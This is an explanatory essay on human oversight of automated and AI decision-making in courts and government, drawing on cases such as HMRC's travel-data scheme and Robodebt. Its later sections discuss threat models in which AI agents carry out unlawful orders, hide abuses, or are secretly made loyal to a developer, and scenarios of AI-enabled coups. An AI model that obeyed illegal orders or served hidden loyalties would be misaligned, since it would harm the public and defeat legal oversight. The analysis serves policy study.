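# Human Oversight of AI in Courts, Governments and Other Institutions

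## What human oversight means and what counts as misuse

Human oversight of AI is a person's power to understand, question, change or stop what an AI system recommends or does. Courts, welfare agencies, police forces, armies and insurers use these systems to recommend decisions about people, and sometimes to make them. Lawmakers in many countries have responded by requiring a human somewhere in the process. They hope the human will catch the system's mistakes and hinder anyone who tries to use it for something it should not do. A person well placed to do one of these may be unable to do the other.

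Suppose an official in a benefits office opens a file and sees a recommendation to stop a family's child benefit, because travel records suggest they left the country months ago and never came back. She must approve or reject it. To choose well, she needs to know whether the records include people who booked a flight but never boarded it, and whether the mother still draws a wage from a local employer. She also needs a few minutes to check, and a manager who will not hold a rejection against her.

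Something close to this happened in Britain in 2025, when the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began checking child benefit claims against Home Office travel data on a large scale. The tool was data matching rather than AI, but the official's problem is the same. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, the data record an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for each flagged claimant in payroll records first, which cleared 12% of the matches before the family lost any money. Those staff were not available in time for the full rollout, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers it used instead. It opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending payments at the start and leaving the payroll check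 until the end. According to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, about 13,700 families wrongly lost their payments. One was a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

The missing check would have spared some of these families, but not all. Even in the pilot, HMRC found only 61% of the claimants it suspended to be ineligible, so experienced staff had also let many eligible claimants be suspended. One reason is that payroll records do not cover the self-employed.

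### Where the human sits

A person can oversee a system like this in three ways. She can approve or reject each decision before it takes effect, which is usually called being "in the loop". She can let the system act, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong. Or she can set the rules beforehand and review the results afterwards, without intervening in individual cases. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, makes a similar division in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says people can exercise judgment when the system is designed, while it is operating, or in a later audit. The EDPS considers live oversight the most consequential, because the operator can still intervene before harm occurs.

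The HMRC case fits that ranking badly. The staff who looked up payroll records held the first position. Managers who stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025, after calls from families had mounted, held the second. But the decision that caused most of the damage came from the third position, at a workshop in May 2025 where operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the payroll check. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC had no single senior official responsible for the scheme and did not formally assess what the change might do. By September, colleagues had already removed the step at which a clerk's care would have helped.

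Oversight is meaningful when the person responsible for it has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and sometimes does change it. It is nominal, or rubber-stamping, when a human formally approves decisions but has no real chance of altering them.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, can make oversight nominal without anyone intending it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, the official fails to act because the system raised no alert. In the benefits office, she might never open the file of a family that really has emigrated because nothing flagged it. In an error of commission, she follows the system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence in front of her, such as by stopping a payment when last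 week's payslip is on the screen. Experiments have found the bias in experts too.

Police in Durham, England, ran into this difficulty with a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score, according to the EDPS. Frequent agreement proves little by itself, since officers would also often agree with a good tool. Effective oversight depends on whether they would have noticed a bad score.

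### Error and misuse

Misuse means using an AI tool in breach of the law, a duty or the tool's authorised purpose. On the evidence so far, the HMRC episode was an error. HMRC had a legal route to the travel data, looked for what it was permitted to look for, and began changing the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. The distinction may matter little to the families who lost money, but it matters for oversight because institutions usually want to hear about their errors and not about their misuse of a tool. An error can also become misuse if the people in charge learn that a scheme is unlawful and continue with it.

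The mildest kind of misuse is when an individual user relies on the tool carelessly or dishonestly. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) mention judges and lawyers in the United States, South Africa and Brazil whose rulings or filings cited cases that a chatbot had made up. A dishonest official might decide to refuse a claim, then run the tool repeatedly until it produces a score that seems to justify the refusal. One good reviewer can stop a lot of this, for example by looking up a citation and finding that the case does not exist. This safeguard is weaker when the careless user is also the reviewer, which is often the case.

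Misuse by an institution is harder to stop. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented example, though it too was an automated process rather than AI in the current sense. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual pay averaged over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the second half would average A$1,000 a fortnight, and so appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Recipients who could not show otherwise got a demand for repayment. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported.

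Lawyers and policy staff had raised the problem before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out an earlier royal commission's findings that the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging was unlawful and that the proposal put to Cabinet did not disclose the averaging. The anti-corruption commission found, on the balance of probabilities, that one senior official intentionally misled the other department in 2015 and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

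Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, noticed the flaw in robodebt's averaging through her own work. In early 2016 she began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk about it, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Her warnings went unheeded, and she retired in mid-2017, The Canberra Times reported. The averaging continued until 2019. Taylor had the skill and information to review debts but no authority over the method, and correcting one debt would have left the method in place for everyone else. An outside check also failed at the time. An official misled the Ombudsman's inquiry, which concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law.

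Leaders can also turn a tool against their opponents. Suppose a minister's office asks the benefits agency to run its travel match only on the families of opposition organisers. The data are no worse than before, and some of the flagged families really have moved abroad. An official who reviews these files one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, because the abuse lies in the choice of whom to check, which no single file shows. To detect the abuse, she would have to see the whole list or know who drew it up and why. Even if she then rejects a file, she settles only that case, and the people who gave the order can pass the next file to another official.

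### The jobs people give the reviewer

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, argues that policymakers who call for a human in the loop rarely say what the human is for. It identifies nine possible roles, some of them not very admirable, such as preserving a job or serving as proof that somebody did something. The article points out that nobody can tell whether adding the human has worked without knowing which role the human was meant to fill.

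The most familiar job of human oversight is correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud, send questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite a later audit that found 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The gap is large, although the two sets of cases may have differed to begin with, and 44% is still a dismal error rate for the reviewers.

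People also expect the human to consider the individual. A tool that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can set the estimate aside. Some writers also hold that a person facing a serious decision is owed a human hearing as a matter of dignity, whether or not it makes the decision more accurate.

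A human overseer may also be there to take responsibility. This role is easy to abuse, because an organisation can blame a person for something they couldn't control. Crootof and colleagues recount the case of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Investigators traced the confusion on the bridge largely to a new touchscreen steering system, but the US Navy charged the captain with homicide and later bought a modified version of the system for other destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a more technical paper, classifies the ways such arrangements fail and raises a similar concern. It argues that many of the failures are outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making a scapegoat of the person nearest to them.

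Refusing an unlawful order is not listed as one of the nine roles. The closest are stopping a system in an emergency and slowing it down. The list is not meant to be complete, but the omission may reflect how much of the writing on humans in the loop starts with machines that fail rather than people who misuse machines that work. An official who refuses an unlawful order needs protections that someone checking for errors does not, starting with some assurance that she will keep her job.

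The last job is to give the public grounds for trust. A 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. A human may therefore make a decision look more legitimate even if she contributes nothing to it. This is central to Green's objection that oversight rules can give agencies a false sense of security about tools they should never have adopted.

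### Rules and discretion

Much of this predates computers. The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about "street-level bureaucrats", the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people. They face what Lipsky called an essential paradox, because they must follow rules to treat everyone alike but also use discretion to respond to each person's circumstances. More of one leaves less of the other, and Green notes in a review of this literature that no balance is objectively right.

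HMRC's travel match shows the drawbacks of both fixed rules and discretion. A rule that flags anybody absent for more than 12 weeks applies to everyone equally, but it flagged people in Northern Ireland who had flown out and come home through Ireland and over the land border. An experienced officer with a payroll record could spot some mistaken matches, but such officers are expensive and scarce, and two of them may read the same record differently. Discretion also leaves room for favouritism and prejudice, which is a large part of why governments wanted algorithms.

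Human oversight is meant to combine a machine's consistency with a person's judgment, but it can combine their weaknesses instead. Crootof and colleagues warn of systems in which human slowness delays the machine, human bias makes its results less consistent, and the machine's speed leaves the person no time to think.

### Use in 2026

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for public-sector AI in the United States, citing the White House's policy framework and a wave of state legislation. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are combining human review with inventories of AI systems and impact assessments. Spatola fears that officials will mistake the presence of a human for human judgment. In Europe, guidance from the EDPS (2026) calls for oversight in proportion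 to the risk, with more formal and robust checks where a system could seriously affect people's rights.

AI is used in courts in ways that carry very different levels of risk. India's Supreme Court has used it to translate documents, and Brazil's to sort through thousands of appeals. Individual judges and lawyers have also started using chatbots on their own initiative. In a UNESCO survey run between September 2023 and April 2024, 44% of respondents had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided any training on AI. The respondents included prosecutors, lawyers and support staff, so the 44% figure is not for judges alone. Use has very probably grown in the more than two years since the survey. The United Nations Development Programme still cited it in 2026, adding that 73% of respondents wanted mandatory regulation.

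## Reasons for keeping a human responsible for the decision

The usual reason for keeping a human in charge is that they will catch mistakes. This only works if the human is better than the machine, or at least good at spotting its errors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect this reason to weaken as the technology improves, but they still want to keep human judges and jurors.

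Four common reasons for keeping a human responsible for the decision do not depend on the human's accuracy: somebody must answer for the decision, a person can respond to a fact that no rule foresaw, those who judge should be open to judgment themselves, and people accept bad news more readily when someone has heard them out. One way to test these reasons is to suppose that the AI is better at the job. For example, the official in the benefits office might get 80 of every 1,000 files wrong when she works alone, while the AI gets 50 wrong. If she reviews the AI's recommendations, corrects 20 of its mistakes and overturns 35 of its right answers, 65 files end up wrong. That is fewer than when she worked alone, but more than if the office used the AI without her review.

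### The case for letting the AI decide

Volokh (2019), an American law professor, argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that a program could replace a human judge, because judges should be assessed by their output, whatever process produced it. He proposes a test in which a program and perhaps ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts reads them without knowing who wrote which. If the program persuades the panel at least as often as the average judge does, Volokh considers it good enough for the job. It need not match the best judge in the country, because no court system can staff itself entirely with judges like that.

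Volokh compares letting an AI decide cases to promoting a junior lawyer. A law firm stops checking a junior lawyer's drafts once the partners trust her work. Similarly, judges who almost never need to change an AI's draft opinions could let it decide. Litigants might even benefit, since human judges can favour a charming witness, a lawyer who gave money to their election campaign, or the side preferred by a president who could promote them. Volokh would start with arbitration between consenting parties, and accepts that AI judges in ordinary American courts would need constitutional amendments.

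Persuasion is an odd measure of a judge, though, because a panel can assess the reasoning in an opinion but can't tell whether a witness lied. For findings of fact, Volokh proposes a different test that uses cases where the examiners already know the truth. The comparison with a promotion also fits the risk of error better than the risk of misuse. Someone who gains control of an AI judge after it has passed its test can change the result in every court that uses it, whereas a partner who turns dishonest damages her own cases. Volokh treats hacking as one of the main practical worries.

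In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues against the idea that a person facing a serious decision is entitled to have a human make it. European data protection law comes close to granting this right by restricting solely automated decisions. Huq discusses a case that seems to favour human decision-makers. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was denied federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

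Huq responds that the effects on everyone else matter too. Criminal courts convict some innocent people, and the law tolerates this if the system as a whole keeps the risk low enough. Huq therefore asks whether the system that judged Taylor was a bad one, and whether adding a human would improve it. Adding a human might well make it worse. Two studies that Huq cites found that probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made its predictions less accurate. Limiting human review to people who lose and appeal would not be enough either. The better-off and better-informed would probably appeal more often, some of those appealing would be lying, and the reviewer would have no easy way to tell which. In a bail case, wrongly granting an appeal may lead to a violent crime.

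Huq's main evidence of human inconsistency comes from American sentencing. Federal judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. A 2014 study by Crystal Yang, which Huq cites, found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant could get six months longer just by being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. These findings are a problem for the view that discretion fits the sentence to the person. They do not prove that the mandatory guidelines gave better sentences, since judges who all apply an unjust rule will also agree with each other. Huq concedes that disparity alone does not show a flaw.

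Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that meets the industry's usual standards and does not rely on flawed training data. Agencies would audit the whole system rather than review single cases. But Huq also says that many of the tools governments were using in 2020 were highly flawed. Until an agency replaces such a tool, someone in Catherine Taylor's position could not get the well-calibrated decision they had a right to.

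### Someone must answer for the decision

The argument from responsibility is that a human must be responsible when an institution takes away someone's income or liberty, because some person should have to explain the decision and face consequences if it was careless or dishonest. An AI system cannot be held responsible in this way, since it has no job to lose and no court can punish it.

Both premises still hold if the AI is more accurate, because it still gets 50 files wrong and somebody can still use it dishonestly. But the conclusion is weaker than it seems. It requires only that some person be responsible, and that could be the head of the agency, who chose the tool but has never opened a file.

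In practice, the blame often falls on someone much further down the hierarchy. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off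 the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission on the accident described systemic problems at the plant but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made serious mistakes. But they had the wrong information and worked in a badly designed control room, and the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

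A benefits official with two minutes per file and no access to payroll records can end up in the same position. Her signature makes her responsible for stopping the family's benefits, and a manager can discipline her for it. This is a serious objection to the argument from responsibility, because requiring a human to answer for each decision gives an institution a reason to hire people to take the blame.

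The best reply is that people should be responsible for what they control. The official should answer for ignoring the payslip on her screen. Whoever set her caseload, or removed the payroll check, should answer for the mistakes she could not have caught. This reply preserves the argument for human responsibility, but it moves most of the responsibility to more senior people, who are harder to hold to account. HMRC's travel-data scheme had no single senior official responsible for it. In the robodebt case, Australia's anti-corruption commission did not publish its findings about an official's 2015 conduct until 2026.

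The reply also implies that an official with no real control over a decision should not sign it. An agency is easier to hold responsible when it openly says that a machine decides and names the executive who answers for it than when it hides the machine's role by having a clerk sign the decisions.

### The fact that no rule foresaw

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a demanding idea of individual justice, in which a decision-maker must assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Predictive algorithms work by generalising from earlier cases, so if the state owes people individual justice, only human judgment can provide it.

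*Do We Need a Right Against Automated Justice?* (Chowdhary, 2025), written by an Indian judicial officer, gives the example of compensation for injury. Two people with the same 45% permanent disability may have lost different amounts, depending on their jobs, ages and earnings, and a fixed formula could miss this. However, a programmer can add these factors to the formula. It is harder to add a fact that nobody thought to ask about, such as the patient's refusal of blood transfusions in the surgical case described earlier.

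Even if an AI makes fewer mistakes on average than human officials do, its mistakes may all fall on people with unusual lives, and it may keep making them. Huq replies that much of the law leaves no room for unusual facts. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour, for example, applies whatever the driver's reasons, unlike a duty to drive reasonably. If a tool keeps missing something relevant, Huq thinks the agency should fix the tool, because correcting decisions one at a time may delay the fix.

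Agencies often learn from individual files what a tool is missing. A Queensland compliance officer, for example, spotted the flaw in robodebt through her own work on cases.

*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) argues that predictive algorithms are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. The law has traditionally drawn its authority from careful attention to the person, while these algorithms draw theirs from patterns in a population. This version of the argument does not depend on whether the algorithm gets the answer right.

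Huq grants part of this, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both are probably right. But if the screen turned out to be red, the owner would just have been unlucky, whereas the friend's mistake would suggest a problem with her eyesight, because only her belief depended on the screen's color at that moment. Huq concludes that statistics are good enough for predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss court, but may be less suitable for deciding whether someone did something and deserves blame.

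The benefits office can use a travel booking to guess where the mother was, based on what travellers with bookings usually do. A payslip is better evidence of where she was, but a machine can read one too, and a tired official can still rely on the general pattern. The puzzle is therefore a reason to require evidence about the individual, and having a human decide is only one way to meet that requirement.

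That reply does not refute Binns's stricter claim, but the claim is more open to dispute than it was in 2022, because a language model can now read a claimant's letter about circumstances nobody foresaw and respond to it. Someone who accepts Binns's conclusion has to explain why the model is still only generalising, and why an experienced official who recalls similar families she has dealt with is doing something different.

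### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be liable to such decisions themselves, so that the judge and the judged could in some meaningful sense change places. They call this principle role-reversibility. Their model is the criminal jury, whose members can look at the accused and think that, with worse luck, they might have been on trial. Because an AI cannot change places with a defendant, they argue that it should not judge one, however accurate it is. They would accept robots as jurors once robots also stand trial.

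In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say the principle holds even if machines become better in every practical respect. They add that being able to imagine oneself on trial makes it easier to show mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

Huq doubts that mercy can support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy and it has become rare even in criminal courts. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues that role-reversibility (the judge could one day be in the defendant's place) matters because of what it achieves, and that there may be other ways to achieve it with AI judges. A human judge who is exempt from her own rulings might become callous or favour her own class. If tests showed that an AI did neither, there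 would be much less reason to want it to share the defendant's risk.

Defenders can answer that they object to who holds the power, however well it is used. Someone who thinks free people should govern themselves may reject even a very good ruler from outside. This argument is probably more convincing to people who see a criminal verdict as something citizens do to one another than to those who see it as a service the state provides.

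The case for reciprocity also depends on the kind of decision, and is most persuasive where the state condemns and punishes. Few people would say that a mistaken tax calculation is worse because the calculator pays no tax. Human decision-makers also differ in how likely they are to be subject to the kind of decision they make. A wealthy judge may be very unlikely ever to face the charge in front of her, while a benefits official may well claim child benefit herself.

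### Being heard

An institution needs the people it rules against to accept most of its decisions, or it will have to impose every decision by force. People more readily accept a decision against them when an official has listened to them. If a machine cannot listen in the way that matters to them, a human should hear them before the institution rules against them.

The second premise comes from research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler. Huq writes that this research found people more likely to obey the law after they have had a chance to be heard by an official, but notes that a 2017 review challenged the evidence. *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, an account of a public discussion, mentions research in which people viewed human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference known as the human-AI fairness gap.

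*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a survey experiment in Britain in which participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail risk assessments, run either by people or with AI. Descriptions that stressed the AI's efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. When the descriptions stressed that the AI's decisions were hard to understand or challenge, or that the government could not easily stop relying on it, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. Participants were only reading about these systems and had not just lost benefits themselves, so the experiment is better evidence of public support for AI than of how people react to decisions against them.

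The argument would still hold for a more accurate AI, as long as people still care who decides. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under community pressure, it went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found far fewer. The city had to deal with residents' distrust, but giving way to it meant digging up more good pipes and missing bad ones.

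Attitudes may also change. Huq suggests that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to our children, and that some people already prefer a machine. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to explain her life to a hurried stranger who dislikes her, and users of a therapy chatbot have said it is easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

People's acceptance of a decision is valuable only when the decision deserves it. A sympathetic official with no power to restore a family's child benefit may calm them down and discourage them from appealing, which would help the agency but harm the family. Acceptance is therefore a good reason to keep a human responsible only if the person who listens can change the result.

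### Which decisions are mechanical

Judges disagree about how far these reasons should keep AI out of their own work. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who became Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales) in 2021, has proposed that AI might decide largely mechanical matters. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, insists on a human judge.

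Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports the retired UK Supreme Court justice's view that AI can help judges find their way through the documents in a complex fraud case but lacks a judge's empathy. He thinks impressions and moral and emotional responses are a proper part of judging. He also expects people to be less willing to accept losing a case if the decision seems to come from a machine.

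Sumption's description fits a custody dispute much better than a calculation of interest on an unpaid invoice, and Vos's proposal is most attractive for calculations of that kind. Huq draws a similar line on practical grounds, and would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element. But mechanical cases are hard to identify. HMRC's count of the weeks a family had spent abroad and robodebt's averaging both looked like simple arithmetic. HMRC's arithmetic was correct, but somebody still had to find out whether the family had boarded the plane. Robodebt's averaging was itself unlawful. A case can safely be treated as mechanical only when the parties agree on the facts and the method is settled law, which rules out some cases that a busy court or agency might want to automate.

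### In every case or only on appeal

Reciprocity requires a human decision-maker in every case it covers, because if defendants had to appeal to reach a human judge, a machine would make the final decision for everyone who did not appeal. For criminal guilt and punishment, reciprocity is a good enough reason to keep a human decision-maker even if that makes decisions somewhat less accurate. It is a much weaker reason in routine benefits and tax cases.

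Individual justice, as Binns understands it, also seems to require a human to review every case. Binns warns that using human judgment unevenly can itself be unjust, for example if only claimants who complained had their circumstances properly considered. In the benefits office, having a human review all 1,000 files would lead to 15 more wrong decisions than the AI would make alone, and those would affect families too. An appeal is enough for someone who wants human review only because it catches unusual facts, since the claimant usually knows what is unusual about her own life.

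The need to be heard is also a reason to offer an appeal, or a hearing before a refusal takes effect, but almost no one insists on a hearing before accepting a payment. Responsibility requires a named person in charge of every system, but it doesn't require a human to decide every case.

An appeal is a poor substitute for earlier review if the harm comes first. A family wrongly flagged by HMRC's travel match could go without money while it proved its case. Huq's point about who appeals also supports earlier review. If confident and well-advised people appeal most, many people harmed by the system's mistakes will never reach a human.

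Appeals protect people even less against misuse by those in charge. A family singled out for its politics will still lose its appeal if it really has moved abroad.

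## Officials who can refuse or report an unlawful order

A minister needs other people's help to single out a family for its politics, even if he might later defeat the family's appeal. For his office to run the travel match only on the families of opposition organisers, someone has to compile the names, an analyst has to match them with the travel data, a lawyer may have to approve the use of the data, and clerks have to open the enquiries and stop the payments.

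Any of these people can obstruct the order. The analyst can refuse, ask for the instruction in writing, or leave the request in a queue until someone senior asks about it. The lawyer can advise that the match is unlawful. A clerk who recognises several surnames from a news report about a protest can go to an ombudsman, a member of parliament or a journalist, and a court may then order the agency to stop. The minister can look for more willing staff, but that takes time and creates more witnesses.

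*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why American officials sometimes resist a president. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it. If they do break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge them. They also have political and moral commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the public learned of many abuses only because employees or officers spoke up. Their examples include the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers in 1968, and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

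A refusal stops an order only if the leader cannot find someone else to carry it out, whereas a single person can expose it. If 20 people handle the list of opposition families, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it whatever the others do, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But real officials influence one another, and they share a boss and a fear of losing their pensions, so one threat may silence all 20. However, a minister who expects a leak may never give the order, which nobody will count as a success.

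Staff also slow down lawful changes. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, an article about the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, point out that a president's orders often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. They compare the civil service to ballast because its size and continuity make it hard for the state to change direction quickly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because they cannot run without people's work, and that this influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

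### When AI agents do the work

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision. O'Keefe and colleagues expect four things to change if such agents take over officials' work.

Leaders would meet less resistance from AI agents than from officials. An agent has no career to lose and can't be sent to prison, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise it for obedience to the people in charge unless the law requires otherwise. In the benefits office, the minister's request would become a line in the agent's instructions. Schneier and Sanders warn that a single change of prompt could turn an automated welfare programme against one group. Swapping one AI system for another is also much simpler than replacing tens of thousands of officials.

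Fewer abuses would come to light, because developers will build government agents to keep secrets. If only two people know about the list instead of 20, the chance that at least one reports it falls from 88% to 19%, on the same assumptions as before. O'Keefe and colleagues also suspect that officials would come to prefer AI for their most controversial work.

AI agents could also act too fast for the courts to intervene. An agency could use them to suspend thousands of payments before a judge had read the first complaint. Affected families could still sue, but remedies after the fact are harder to win, especially against the federal government, and may come too late to help much.

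Finally, it could become hard to prove who was responsible. People can usually establish whether someone is a federal officer, although American immigration agents have recently begun wearing masks. An AI agent working online need not reveal that it belongs to a government. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an attack on a rival politician's computer.

The prediction about exposure is the easiest to dispute. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI agents are in principle much easier to audit than people, since they reason in text and create records as they work. A clerk's motives for picking a file leave no such record. But the records help only if someone outside the minister's control can read them, and in military and intelligence work the government may classify them.

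### South Korea, December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators voted within hours to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. According to Forethought, various commanders refused orders during the crisis, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

The case supports the argument, but the commanders did not end martial law by themselves. Some soldiers obeyed and went to the Assembly. The country also had a legislature that could still meet and members willing to go there at night. If the legislators had stayed at home, the same refusals might only have delayed the enforcement of martial law.

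In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators have always depended on other people, and that coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced soldiers and obeyed only the leader, he would not have to persuade anyone. He would not need to automate the whole army either, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

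One scenario from Davidson and colleagues begins without a conspiracy. During a confrontation with a rival power, a military hurriedly buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state later gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out. They also discuss AI that a developer has secretly made loyal to himself, and small groups that keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

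This extreme case depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and the robot scenario also requires armed forces to hand over much of their weaponry. AI has advanced a great deal since the report came out in April 2025, but generals can still decline to deploy it. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious and public scrutiny to push developers towards systems that obey the law. They are less sure than O'Keefe and colleagues that such obedience is the default, and worry more about a crisis in which the scrutiny lapses. A government that wanted to harass its opponents through the benefits system would need much less capable AI and no robots.

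### Officials who obey

Most of the staff on Australia's robodebt scheme kept working on it despite the early legal advice and a compliance officer's warnings. The scheme had many of the human checks that AI might remove, but they failed to stop it for about four years.

My Lai is also a case of obedience. The soldiers who killed the villagers could have refused, and the American public did not hear of the killings until the following year. Exposure led to reforms and some accountability, but it came too late to save the villagers.

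These cases don't show how often officials refuse or report unlawful orders, because a list of scandals leaves out abuses that nobody reported and orders that leaders were too nervous to give. But even if officials refused only one unlawful order in ten, replacing them with AI agents that never refuse would remove a safeguard. A stronger objection to keeping officials for this reason is that the agents might refuse more often than people do, which depends on how their developers build them.

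### Staff who block lawful policies

Unelected officials like the analyst and the clerk can also obstruct lawful policies. Suppose a party wins an election after promising to stop child benefit once a family has been abroad for eight weeks instead of 12, and parliament passes the law. Officials who find it cruel can delay files, ask for more legal advice and wait for the next election, just as they might to resist the list of opposition families.

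Those who worry about automation accept much of this. Schneier and Sanders grant that AI could help new leaders quickly do what voters elected them to do. O'Keefe and colleagues see significant benefits in a president who can carry out his policies, and say reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on him. On the other side, they cite the sociologist Max Weber, who regarded officials' partial independence from politicians as a structural feature of modern government. His description is fair, but an official can't use it to decide when to exercise her independence.

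The democratic case for protecting open refusal and reporting is much stronger than the case for protecting quiet delay. When an official refuses and says which law the order would break, her superiors can answer her or go to court, which may tell her she is wrong. If she deliberately loses the file instead, nobody can test her reasons, and voters can't tell whether she is protecting the law or her own opinions. But delay is safer for the official, and where protections are poor, it may be all she dares to do.

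### A supplier that refuses

If AI agents replace many of the officials, the company that supplies the agents will be one of the few parties left that can refuse. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried something like this with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The facts are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

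Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

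According to the radio station WFMD, the department's spokesman said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore largely about who would decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power". With "all lawful uses" in the contract, the department's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge what was lawful. They would have little law to apply to autonomous weapons because, as Forethought notes, only a departmental directive governs them, and the government could rescind it at any time.

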